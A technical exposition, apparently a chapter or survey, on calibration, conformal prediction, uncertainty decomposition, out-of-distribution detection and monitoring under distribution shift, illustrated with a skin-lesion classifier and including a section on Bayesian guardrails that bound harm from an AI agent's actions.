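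Even this weaker requirement is too strong when scores can take any value in a range. Patients then rarely share a score, so the calibration data will rarely contain more than one patient with a score of exactly 0.3127. In one possible case, every diagnosis is a fair coin flip, so the true probability is 50% at every score. In another, each exact score determines the diagnosis in a pattern too fine to notice, so the true probability is always 0 or 1. A sample with no repeated scores looks the same in both cases.

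Gupta and colleagues proved that an interval that is valid for the true probability in all such worlds must also contain the actual outcome, 0 or 1, just as often. In the coin-flip world with 90% confidence, at least 80% of the intervals must therefore run from 0 to 1, even with unlimited data. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, therefore have no distribution-free guarantee, though both may work well for a particular network.

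**Binning** restores a guarantee by giving many patients the same probability. The engineer sorts the 1,000 calibration cases by melanoma score, divides them into ten bins of 100, and reports the share of melanomas in each bin. If the top bin contains 24 melanomas, every new patient in that bin gets a probability of 24%, whether their softmax score was 15% or 99%.

With bins fixed in advance, Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of about 17 percentage points for all ten bins at once, with 95% confidence, so the true share in the top bin could be anywhere from 7% to 41%. Using five bins would reduce the margin to about 12 points but make the probabilities coarser. A margin of 5 points with ten bins would require about 12,000 cases. Exact binomial bounds are tighter for rare events. If a bin of 100 cases contains no melanomas, the upper bound is about 5%. Engineers usually choose the bin edges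 from the same calibration data. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) proves that a calibration guarantee still holds when they do.

**Venn-Abers predictors** let the data choose the bins and return two probabilities. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a version that leaves the trained classifier unchanged:

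1. Add the new photograph to the calibration data with the label "not melanoma".
2. Fit the curve that best matches the labels without ever falling as the score rises (isotonic regression), and read off its value for the new photograph. This is *p*₀.
3. Repeat both steps with the label "melanoma" to get *p*₁.

The fitted curve rises in steps, and the height of each step is the share of melanomas among its cases. If the new photograph joins a step with 3 melanomas among 20 cases, and the steps otherwise stay the same, *p*₀ is 3/21, or 14%, and *p*₁ is 4/21, or 19%. The value matching the true label is guaranteed to be perfectly calibrated. If someone could pick *p*₁ for every patient with melanoma and *p*₀ for everyone else, the chosen probabilities would match the observed frequencies. Nobody knows the true label in advance, but the choice makes little difference when the two values are close.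 A wide gap indicates that the calibration data contain few similar scores.

Users who need one number can combine the two probabilities. A formula in *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) gives 18.3% here, slightly closer to 50% than the midpoint. However, the proof covers only the pair, not the combined number. The original method in *Venn-Abers predictors* (2012) also refits the scoring model for each possible label, which takes more computation. Both versions handle only yes-or-no questions, so the clinic would need a separate predictor for each diagnosis. *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors* (Petej and Vovk, 2026) extends the approach to numerical answers without fixed limits by adding an element of conformal prediction.

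**Multicalibration** requires probabilities to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups. An algorithm looks for a group and a score level at which the stated probability differs from the observed frequency by more than a set tolerance. It shifts the probabilities there by the difference and repeats the search. Each shift lowers the average squared error by the share of cases affected times the square of the difference. The squared error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, so the process must stop.

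The guarantee carries over to new patients only if every combination of group and score level contains enough cases. Suppose the clinic has 100 calibration cases from patients over 70, spread evenly over ten score levels. A level with one melanoma among its ten cases is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%. A less demanding target, multiaccuracy, requires only that the average stated probability is right in each group. Gibbs and colleagues point out that their goal for prediction sets has the same form.

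### Testing for hidden gaps

A reviewer who receives a finished system can start by checking coverage in groups listed beforehand, using fresh test cases. Suppose one group has 40 patients, each with a 90% prediction set, and 8 of the sets miss the right diagnosis. If the true coverage were 90%, 8 or more misses would occur about 4% of the time. But a reviewer who checks ten such groups has about a 35% chance of seeing at least one result that bad, even if the true coverage is 90% in all of them. The tests therefore need the same kind of correction as a choice among ten models.

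Checking a list of groups can't reveal a gap in a group that nobody thought to list. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) turns the search into a prediction task. For each test case, the reviewer records whether the prediction set contained the right answer. A second model learns to predict this from the input on four fifths of the test cases, then forecasts the result for the remaining fifth. The reviewer repeats this with each fifth held out in turn, so that every case gets a forecast. If conditional coverage is exactly 90% everywhere, no model can beat a constant forecast of 90% except by luck.

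The improvement over the constant forecast is called the *excess risk of the target coverage*, or ERT. Braun and colleagues recommend a version that estimates how far coverage is from the target, averaged over patients. In the example of 95% and 45% coverage, this estimate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 45 = 9 percentage points if the model can tell the groups apart, and about zero if it can't.

Braun and colleagues compared ERT with older tests on simulated data in which only one of eight inputs affected coverage. The true average deviation in coverage was 9.8 points. With 1,500 test cases, ERT estimated 9.1 points, and its estimate was close to zero for sets with perfect conditional coverage. A common alternative, which clusters similar cases and averages the coverage gaps, gave 1.6 points for the bad sets and 1.4 for the perfect ones. Another test, which searches for the slice of the data with the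 worst coverage, gave 74% for the bad sets and 79% for the perfect ones, so it would have wrongly flagged the perfect sets.

Gaps can exist even when ERT is low. Apart from sampling error, the method gives a lower bound on the deviation, and a weak second model will find little. On eight real datasets, the simple clustering approach recovered about half as much deviation as the better models did. Small groups are also hard to find. If 1% of patients had no coverage at all and everyone else had 90.9%, the average deviation would be only 1.8 points, while the estimates in the simulation typically varied by 0.7 to 0.9 points between runs. The two-worlds argument also applies to the reviewer, who cannot detect a cluster of failures too rare to appear in the test data.

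### Coverage and quality

Any classifier can get a marginal guarantee, so having one is little evidence that a method is good. Conditional coverage does not prove quality either. Barber and colleagues note that a method meets even its strictest form if it gives a random 90% of patients the full list of labels and the rest an empty set.

A marginal guarantee still limits how widespread failures can be. Colombo proved that at least a share 1 − δ of inputs have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ, for any δ between 0 and 1. With the clinic's 99% target, at least 90% of images have coverage of 90% or more. If more than 10% of images had lower coverage, the misses would exceed 1% of patients. With a 90% target, the same formula guarantees only that at least 80% of images have coverage of at least 50%. The formula doesn't identify which images fall below these levels in either case.

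Colombo also gives a bound that improves when coverage varies little between inputs. On a standard image test with a 95% target, the basic formula guarantees 50% coverage for nine tenths of the images. If the variance estimate is accurate, using it would raise the guaranteed coverage for those images to about 70%.

A buyer comparing suppliers should ask for coverage in each important group as well as set sizes, because choosing on average set size alone can favor the wrong method. Braun and colleagues found that better conditional coverage often came with larger sets, because hard cases need them. A supplier can lower its average by giving hard cases sets that are too small.

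## Recognising what the model does not know

Calibration and coverage measure how often a model is wrong, but not why. Suppose the clinic trains a second model to predict whether a dermatologist would order a biopsy, and it gives each photograph in a group a 50% chance. If that probability is calibrated, dermatologists would biopsy half of these lesions. The uncertainty is aleatoric if every lesion is borderline. It is epistemic if dermatologists can easily see which half need a biopsy and which half are harmless, but the model can't tell them apart. A better model would reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

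### Why ordinary labels do not teach a model its own ignorance

One popular approach trains a network to estimate how uncertain its own predicted probability is. The network returns a distribution over possible probabilities rather than a single figure such as 50%. This distribution may be a narrow peak at 50% or a flat spread from 0 to 100%. Developers train the network on ordinary labelled cases by minimising a loss. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) proved that the usual losses do not reward a spread that accurately reflects the network's uncertainty.

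A coin toss is enough to see the problem. Let *Q* be the reported distribution for the probability θ of heads, let $\bar\theta$ be its mean, and let *y* be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Averaging the squared error over *Q* gives

$$E_{\theta \sim Q}\left[(\theta-y)^2\right] = (\bar\theta-y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_Q(\theta)$$

Any spread adds to the loss, however the coin lands, so the network minimises its loss by reporting no spread. After two heads in three tosses, it would report that θ is exactly two thirds, with no uncertainty. The same happens with every convex loss, including the log loss that most classifiers use.

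Developers often add a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from a flat distribution. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the influence of a flat prior fades as data accumulate, but this penalty applies to each training case, so its influence does not fade in the same way. Bengs and colleagues proved that if λ is too small, the reported spread is zero from the start, and if λ is too large, the reported distribution never settles on the true probability. They did not rule out every value in between. For their simulation with a fair coin, the table shows the entropy of the reported distribution, where 0 means complete certainty and about 10 means complete ignorance.

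| Penalty weight λ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

After ten tosses, the reported uncertainty is anywhere from none to nearly total, depending on λ, a number the developer picked. A coin that landed heads 5% of the time gave similar results. Developers could lower λ as the data grow, but then they would be setting the uncertainty by hand.

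### Two labels for each case

Collecting more than one label per case can distinguish borderline cases from a mixture of clear ones. Suppose the biopsy model gives each of 200 photographs a 50% chance. If one dermatologist labels each photograph, about 100 will get a "yes" either way. When a second dermatologist independently labels the same photographs, the two will disagree on about 100 if all the lesions are borderline and on none if all are clear.

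Real data will usually fall between these extremes. Suppose both dermatologists say yes to 80 lesions, both say no to 80, and they disagree on 40. Let *p* be the share of all dermatologists who would biopsy a given lesion, and $\bar p$ its average over the group. Then

$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{E[\,p(1-p)\,]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

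Two independent dermatologists disagree about a lesion with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the aleatoric part is half the disagreement rate, or 0.10. Subtracting this from the total of 0.25 leaves 0.15 for the epistemic part. The engineer can conclude that about 60% of the uncertainty comes from differences between lesions that the model fails to detect. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 200 photographs. The 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 25%, and at that rate the two parts would be equal.

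In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) build this idea into training. Their model predicts both labels and can use one when predicting the other. An expert gains nothing from seeing someone else's answer, so how much the model's prediction improves measures what it doesn't know. In the example, the first dermatologist said "yes" to 100 lesions, and the second agreed on 80 of them. Seeing the first "yes" raises the predicted probability of a second from 50% to 80%, and 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) gives the same epistemic variance of 0.15. Johnson and colleagues proved that if the model's probabilities for pairs of labels are calibrated, this variance is correct for each group of cases that the model can't tell apart.

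The variance also limits how far the model's probability $\hat p$ can be from *p*. Among cases with variance *V*, at most a share β have a gap of $\sqrt{V/\beta}$ or more. With β set to 0.05, a *V* of 0.0005 means that at least 95% of such lesions have a true share within 10 percentage points of the prediction. With a *V* of 0.15, the formula gives more than 100 points, so it sets no useful limit.

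This result assumes a calibrated model, and training does not ensure that. For yes-or-no questions, a calibration set with two labels per case removes the assumption. If $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are independent labels for the same image *X*,

$$E\left[(Y_1-\hat p)(Y_2-\hat p) \mid X\right] = (p-\hat p)^2$$

With a single label, the squared error would also include the noise *p*(1 − *p*). The product of the errors on two labels leaves this noise out, so its average over the calibration set estimates the average squared gap for any model and any population. The impossibility proofs for single-image probabilities assume one label per case, so they do not apply here.

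This approach requires a lot of data. With 1,000 double-labelled photographs, Hoeffding's margin on the average product is about 0.048. Even if the observed average were zero, the clinic could guarantee only that the root-mean-square gap is at most 22 percentage points. Johnson and colleagues used a million pairs to illustrate their intervals.

They also tested the method on small photographs of ten kinds of object, with each photograph labelled by more than 50 people. An ensemble of eight networks estimated its average squared gap, summed over the ten kinds, at 0.014, but the actual figure was 0.053. On a harder version with scrambled pixels and extra classes, the actual gap rose to 0.148 but the ensemble's estimate stayed at 0.014. The best model trained on pairs estimated 0.054 on the easier version and 0.153 on the harder one, close to its actual gaps of 0.052 and 0.150. A network trained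 with the kind of loss that Bengs and colleagues criticised estimated 0.053 on the easier version, when its actual gap was 0.430.

In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) extend the theory to any number of labels per case. Their predictor returns a mixture of possible label distributions, for example "half of these lesions are certain to be biopsied and half are certain not to be". The predictor is higher-order calibrated if, among all cases that get the same mixture, the true label distributions occur in those proportions. They prove that a higher-order calibrated predictor's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty equals the true average over those cases, with no assumption about the population.

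Nobody observes the true distributions directly, so the predictor has to learn from *k* labels per case. Two labels are enough for the split in the example, but recovering the full mixture takes many more. For a yes-or-no question, the extra error falls only as $1/\sqrt{k}$, so reducing it to 0.1 takes 100 labels per case. Ahdritz and colleagues also bound the number of cases needed. To learn how the pairs of labels are distributed to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, the clinic would need about 1,000 double-labelled photographs for each group that gets the same prediction. With all five diagnoses instead of yes or no, it would need about 2,700.

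The labels must be independent. If the second dermatologist sees the first one's answer and tends to go along with it, the two will disagree less often, and the engineer will mistake noise for something a better model could learn. Some outcomes occur only once. A patient either develops a second melanoma within five years or doesn't, and nobody can observe a second outcome for the same patient. Ahdritz and colleagues regard this limit as inherent in the task.

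### What a Bayesian guarantee assumes about the prior

Bayesian methods can work with only one label per case because they start from a prior. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to bound the risk of harm from an AI agent's actions. A guardrail blocks an action if it is too likely to cause harm under a plausible theory of the world. Suppose an agent at the clinic proposes to send a patient home without seeing a doctor, and three theories about such lesions remain plausible given the data so far.

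| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm if the patient goes home |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9.9% | 1% |
| C | 0.1% | 30% |

The average chance of harm is about 0.2%, but B or C could be the true theory. If the data are independent draws from one population, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by its chance of harm and takes its estimate from the theory with the largest product. Here that is B, under which the chance of harm is 1%. Bengio and colleagues proved that this estimate is at least as high as the true chance once there is enough data, but their theorem doesn't give the amount needed.

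An agent's own actions affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent. For this case, the guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it, and takes the highest chance of harm among the theories it keeps. This bound holds at all times, with confidence 1 − δ, if

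$$\alpha < \delta \times P(\text{true theory})$$

where *P* is the prior probability. The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability does not rise on average as data arrive. The chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. Otherwise, the true theory always keeps a posterior probability above δ times its prior, which is more than α, so the guardrail never drops it.

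If the true theory had a prior of 1% and the clinic wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05%. The guardrail then keeps theory C and puts the risk at 30%, almost 140 times the average, so it would probably keep the patient at the clinic. A true theory with a smaller prior requires a smaller α, which usually means keeping more theories. If the true theory's prior is zero, there is no guarantee. Since nobody knows which theory is true, the engineer also has to justify a minimum value for the true theory's prior.

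Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game in which an agent picks among ten actions and dies if the reward is too high. With 1,024 equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to one, it blocked few actions and the agent often died.

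The obvious objection is that building a system that can compute such posteriors for the real world is the hard part. In a forum post introducing the work, *Can a Bayesian oracle prevent harm from an agent* (2024), a co-author raises this objection and answers "yes, I think so". The post describes the aim as a safety case that involves proofs, not a formal proof of safety. This answer is fair, but it leaves the choice of prior to future work, and AISI lists that choice among its research problems. A prior over ordinary neural networks may not help much, because many of the networks that fit the data could share the same mistake, as members of an ensemble can.

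Bengio, Richardson and colleagues keep this dependence in their later theory, presented in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). Their proof concerns how likely training is to produce a predictor that dangerously underestimates harm. It measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, which they acknowledge can be wrong because of a bad prior or too little data. The proof does not cover honest mistakes caused by missing data.

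### Unfamiliar inputs as a hypothesis test

A prior gives no weight to a disease that nobody thought to include. An engineer can still test whether a new photograph looks like the old ones, without describing what else it might be. The hypothesis under test is that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases. The engineer picks a score that is high for unusual images, such as the distance from the training images in the network's internal representation. The conformal p-value of a new case with score *s* is

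$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the calibration scores. Suppose one of the clinic's 1,000 photographs is unusable, leaving 999. If 4 of the 999 calibration scores exceed the new one, *p* = 5/1,000 = 0.005.

An ordinary patient's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the chance of a p-value of 0.01 or less is at most 1%. This holds for any score, even a useless one. If "ordinary" means "like last year's patients", the engineer doesn't need diagnoses for this test, so calibration is much easier than for prediction sets.

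The 1% false alarm rate is an average over calibration sets. The rate for any one set follows the same Beta distribution as coverage, and for 95% of sets it lies between about 0.5% and 1.7%. To keep the rate at or below 1% with 95% confidence, the engineer should flag only cases with a p-value of 0.005 or less, a threshold the photograph in the example just meets.

When odd cases are rare, most alarms are false even if the false alarm rate is low. Suppose 50 of the clinic's 100,000 patients a year have something the classifier has never seen, and the test catches 80% of them. At a 1% false alarm rate, the staff get about 1,000 false alarms and 40 true ones, so 1 alarm in 26 is real. The danger that staff stop taking the alarms seriously is greater than the burden of extra work, which is small next to the 40,000 patients already referred. Some of the flagged patients would be referred anyway.

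The engineer could instead use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to limit the share of false alarms among the flagged cases. The clinic could also use it to pick out harmless lesions. But with 999 calibration scores, no p-value can be below 0.001, so on a typical day with 274 photographs and a 10% limit, the procedure flags either no photographs or at least three. The clinic sees about one odd case a week, and the procedure would usually miss it, because at least two other photographs would need very small p-values on the same day. A larger calibration set would allow smaller p-values. Combining evidence over many days requires the methods in the next section.

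### Why detection has no such guarantee

The false alarm rate depends only on ordinary cases, and the engineer has a sample of those. The detection rate depends on cases that nobody has collected. If a sixth skin condition looks exactly like a benign mole in photographs, the test will flag it as often as it flags moles. More generally, for any test,

$$\text{detection rate} \le \text{false alarm rate} + \mathrm{TV}$$

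where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new populations give to any set of images. With a 1% false alarm rate and a distance of 0.1, no test can catch more than 11% of the new cases. The 80% in the clinic's example was an assumption.

Ngnie proves in *CP-POL + PPI* that, without assumptions about structure, no test that uses only the inputs can reliably detect new categories. The paper also covers prediction sets whose calibration data contain only some of the possible labels. If 2% of the clinic's patients have a condition outside the five diagnoses, no set can contain the right answer for them. Sets with 99% coverage for everyone else have about 97% coverage overall.

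In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) asked whether an algorithm trained only on familiar cases can approach the best possible detector, whatever the new cases turn out to be. They proved that it can't in general if new and familiar cases may overlap. For many model classes of limited complexity, it still can't when the two never overlap. They also found conditions under which learning is possible, for example when the set of possible inputs is finite and the model class is rich enough.

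A supplier can still measure detection for particular kinds of new case. If a test catches 80 of 100 photographs of eczema, the binomial formula gives a valid lower bound on the detection rate for eczema photographs of that kind, but not for a rash that isn't in the collection. The poor result that Shakir and colleagues got with the top score shows that even this limited check is worth making.

### Learning models that do guarantee detection

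Learning theorists have found ways to guarantee that a system won't give wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs. They assume that the correct rule belongs to a known class, such as linear rules, and that it stays the same when the inputs change. The system can then abstain whenever the data don't determine the answer.

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, proposed the strictest version. An adversary may choose every input. The learner must either answer to within a set accuracy or say "I don't know", in which case it sees the answer, possibly with noise. With high probability, it must never give a wrong answer, and how often it says "I don't know" must be limited.

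For a finite list of noise-free rules, the learner keeps every rule that fits the answers so far and makes a prediction only when all of them agree. Each time it outputs "I don't know", the answer it then receives eliminates at least one rule. If a lesion's thickness is instead an exact weighted sum of five measurements, the learner can predict it for any lesion whose measurements are a weighted sum of those it has already seen, so it outputs "I don't know" at most five times. Noisy answers increase this number, but efficient algorithms still exist for linear rules.

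Requiring a learner never to be wrong can make it answer "I don't know" very often. Suppose a condition occurs only with one particular combination of 20 yes-or-no features. A learner that may make mistakes can answer "no" until the combination first appears, and will be wrong only that once. A learner that must never be wrong may have to answer "I don't know" more than a million times, because each correct answer it is then given rules out only one combination.

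In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser and colleagues (2020) give the learner labelled training cases and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, which an adversary may have chosen. The learner fits a rule to the training data, then searches the same class for another rule that also fits the training data but disagrees with the first on many test inputs. The training data cannot show which rule is right where the two disagree, so the learner abstains on those inputs. It repeats the search until it finds no such rule.

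With *n* training and *n* test cases, the share of wrong answers in the batch and the share of ordinary cases refused both shrink roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, where *d* is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. For linear rules with nine inputs, *d* is 10, so *n* = 1,000 gives 10% before constants and logarithmic factors. Searching for a disagreeing rule is also computationally hard in general, even for linear classifiers.

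*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) made the computation feasible by accepting or refusing the test population as a whole. The learner compares statistics of the training and test inputs, such as averages of products of features. If the comparison passes, the classifier has a proven limit on its error for the test population. The comparison must pass with high probability if the inputs have not changed, but even a tiny change may lead to refusal. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel and colleagues, 2024) gave versions that tolerate moderate shift, and efficient algorithms that refuse only part of the test data.

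| Approach | What the learner may refuse | Where efficient algorithms exist |
|---|---|---|
| Knows what it knows | Single inputs, one at a time | Small finite classes, linear rules |
| Selective learning on arbitrary test inputs | Part of a batch | Combinations of linear rules and decision trees, for well-behaved training inputs |
| Testable learning under shift | The whole test population | Linear classifiers, combinations of them and decision trees, for Gaussian or uniform training inputs |

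Researchers have since extended testable learning to some shallow neural networks. None of these results covers a deep network that classifies photographs, and photographs are far from Gaussian. For now, the clinic could at most use such a method on a simple model with a few measured features. Even then, a new disease that looks like a mole would break the assumption that the correct rule stays the same.

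### Estimating how much remains unseen

An engineer who can't detect every unfamiliar case can still estimate how common some kinds are. This requires a list of the features that define a situation. If the clinic distinguishes five diagnoses, two camera types, four age bands, three skin tones and ten body sites, there are 1,200 possible situations, so its 1,000 photographs must miss some.

The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next patient brings a new situation is

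$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $f_1$ is the number of situations that occur exactly once among *n* cases. To see why, shuffle the 1,000 photographs and look at the last one. Its situation is absent from the other 999 exactly when it occurs only once in the whole set. If 120 situations occur once, the chance is 12%, and one more patient hardly changes it.

This is an estimate, but splitting the data gives a guarantee. The engineer lists the situations in 500 photographs and counts how many of the other 500 show a situation that isn't on the list. If 80 do, the binomial formula gives a 95% upper bound of about 19% on the share of future patients whose situation isn't on the list. Adding the situations from the second half to the list can only lower that share.

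Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to situations that occur fewer than a chosen number of times. They report that about 95% of the probability lies in situations with fewer than five examples, both for data from wearable motion sensors and for 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis code. However, they calculated these figures from observed frequencies instead of the Good-Turing formula. Observed frequencies are zero for situations absent from the data, so the 95% does not include them.

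The result also depends heavily on how finely the engineer divides the situations. In one of the motion datasets, adding sensor tilt and movement intensity turned 14 activities into 78 situations. If the clinic ignored body site, it would have only 120 possible situations, and perhaps 10 of them would occur once, reducing the estimate from 12% to 1%. Pal and colleagues note that merging situations can only hide gaps. The engineer should therefore choose the features before counting and keep those that might affect the classifier's accuracy.

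The clinic's 6.3% bound on the error rate already accounts for patients in rare situations, in proportion to how often those situations occur in the test population. The bound no longer applies if the classifier is used at another clinic where they are common.

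## Keeping a guarantee valid after release

An unchanged classifier can lose its guarantee when the patients, cameras or diseases it is used on change. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports a severe case. Eniolade used the records of 400 patients from a hospital in India to build five models that recognise chronic kidney disease, setting aside 60 of these patients to calibrate prediction sets with a 90% coverage target. On 61 other patients from the same hospital, coverage ranged from 80% to 98%, depending on the model. On 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, it was between 21% and 25%.

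Of the Indian patients, 62.5% had the disease, compared with 24% in Boston. The Boston records also lacked seven of the 24 inputs, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian data. One model gave a single answer for each Boston patient and was right for 23 of the 97. That is also the number who had the disease, so the model may have predicted disease for everyone.

The sample is small, and Eniolade calls the comparison a stress test rather than a validation. It doesn't show how well such models would work at a hospital that records all the inputs. But a drop from 90% to 25% in 97 patients is too large to be due to chance. The prediction sets also gave little warning. A set normally shows doubt by listing both answers, and none of the models did this for any Boston patient, although one returned empty sets for more than half of them.

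### Weighting the calibration cases

The right way to repair a guarantee depends on what has changed. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but each input still has the same probability of each answer. For example, phone photographs might become a larger share of the skin clinic's images. Under concept shift, those probabilities change, for instance because pathologists adopt a new definition of melanoma.

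Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to correct prediction sets for covariate shift. Each calibration case gets a weight *w*(*x*), which is how common its input is now divided by how common it was in the calibration data. The engineer then picks the smallest threshold *q* for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i \le q} w(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i) + w(x)} \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $s_i$ are the calibration scores and *x* is the new input. With equal weights, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

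Suppose half of the clinic's 1,000 calibration photographs came from phones, and phones now supply 80%. Each phone photograph gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each dermatoscope photograph a weight of 0.4. If 80 of the 100 cases above the old 90% threshold are phone photographs, the old sets miss 16% of phone patients and 4% of the others, so coverage in the new mix falls to 86.4%. Weighting raises the threshold until the cases above it carry about 10% of the total weight, which restores 90% coverage. It also reduces precision. By a standard formula, 1,000 cases with these weights give about as much precision as 735 equally weighted ones.

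Gibbs and Candès (2021) point out in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* that this method requires the probability of each answer for a given input to stay the same, and the engineer to know the weights or estimate them very accurately. Engineers often estimate the weights by training a second classifier to tell old photographs from new ones and using its odds as weights. This needs no diagnoses, but any error in the weights affects the coverage. If a new kind of image has no counterpart in the calibration data, no weight can make up for it. Weighting would probably not have fixed the kidney models, because a filled-in value no longer carries any information about the patient.

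### Mild drift

If cases are independent, a change in the population of images and diagnoses lowers coverage by at most the total variation distance between the old population and the new one. For example, a distance of 0.03 reduces a 90% guarantee to 87%. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2023) develops bounds of this kind for data that are not exchangeable. Cauchois and colleagues instead enlarge the sets in advance, so that coverage holds for every population within a stated distance of the old one.

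These results explain why conformal prediction does not fail as soon as the data change slightly. They are harder to turn into a number for the clinic, because measuring the distance between two populations of photographs requires strong assumptions.

### Adjusting the sets after each case

Gibbs and Candès's own method, adaptive conformal inference, requires no knowledge of the change. It does require the right answer after each case. The engineer replaces the fixed miss rate α with a working value $\alpha_t$, builds the next set for coverage of $1-\alpha_t$, and then updates:

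$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a 10% target and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.45 percentage points, which makes the next sets larger. Each hit raises it by 0.05 points. Nine hits cancel one miss, so $\alpha_t$ stays level only if 10% of the sets miss.

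If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the set lists every answer and can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. If it exceeds one, the set is empty and must miss, so $\alpha_t$ falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and adding up the updates gives, after *T* cases,

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

This holds for any data. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which uses the same rule, adds the condition that the engineer must not clip $\alpha_t$ to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping would erase part of the record of past misses.

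Over a year of 100,000 patients, the bound is about 0.2 percentage points. For a single day with 274 patients, the same argument gives a bound of 74 points. The sets could be wrong for 84% of that day's patients without breaking the guarantee, as long as lower error rates on other days offset it.

In practice the method does better than this worst case. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of 12 stocks. Coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90%, while the coverage of sets with a fixed α strayed far from 90% for some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. A larger step size makes the method react faster but also makes the sets swing between too large and too small. They also bounded the method's short-term performance, but assumed a known amount of drift, a particular model of how the data change and a predictor that is never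 retrained. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), removes all three assumptions, though its bounds on short-term coverage hold only if the scores are spread smoothly enough.

The clinic would need confirmed diagnoses for all its patients, or at least for a random sample. If it used only the diagnoses of referred patients, it would correct the sets for those patients and learn nothing about the others.

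### Monitoring by betting

Adjustment can hide a failing classifier because coverage stays on target while the prediction sets grow, so the clinic also needs an alarm. Testing the error rate once a week at the usual 5% level would cause too many false alarms. Even if nothing changed all year, 52 independent tests would have a 93% chance of producing at least one.

An anytime-valid test stays correct however often and however long one looks at the data. Most such tests work like a bet against the claim that all is well. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the classifier gets case *i* wrong and 0 otherwise, and let ε be the tolerated error rate. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, track the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1:

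$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i\,(z_i-\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

The bet size $\lambda_i$ must be between 0 and 1/ε and may depend only on earlier cases. If the error rate never exceeds ε, no bet has a positive expected gain, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1.

Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the chance that such a gambler ever reaches a given wealth by luck. If the gambler stops on first reaching a wealth of 20, the expected wealth is still at most 1. A chance of more than 5% of ever reaching 20 would push the expected wealth above 20 × 5% = 1. An alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off while the error rate is acceptable, even if the clinic checks after every patient for decades.

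For a tolerated error rate of 5%, the engineer could use a bet that doubles the wealth on each error and loses 5.3% on each correct answer. At an error rate of exactly 5% the bet is fair, since 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1. If the true rate rises to 10%, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

$$0.1\,\ln 2 + 0.9\,\ln 0.947 \approx 0.0207$$

per case. The alarm requires a logarithm of ln 20, or about 3.0, so it takes about 145 labelled cases on average. The true average is somewhat higher, though below 180, because the last doubling usually carries the wealth past 20.

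If the clinic confirms the diagnoses of ten randomly chosen patients a day, it will take about two weeks to reach 145 cases. In that time the clinic sees about 4,000 patients, and the higher error rate causes about 200 extra mistakes.

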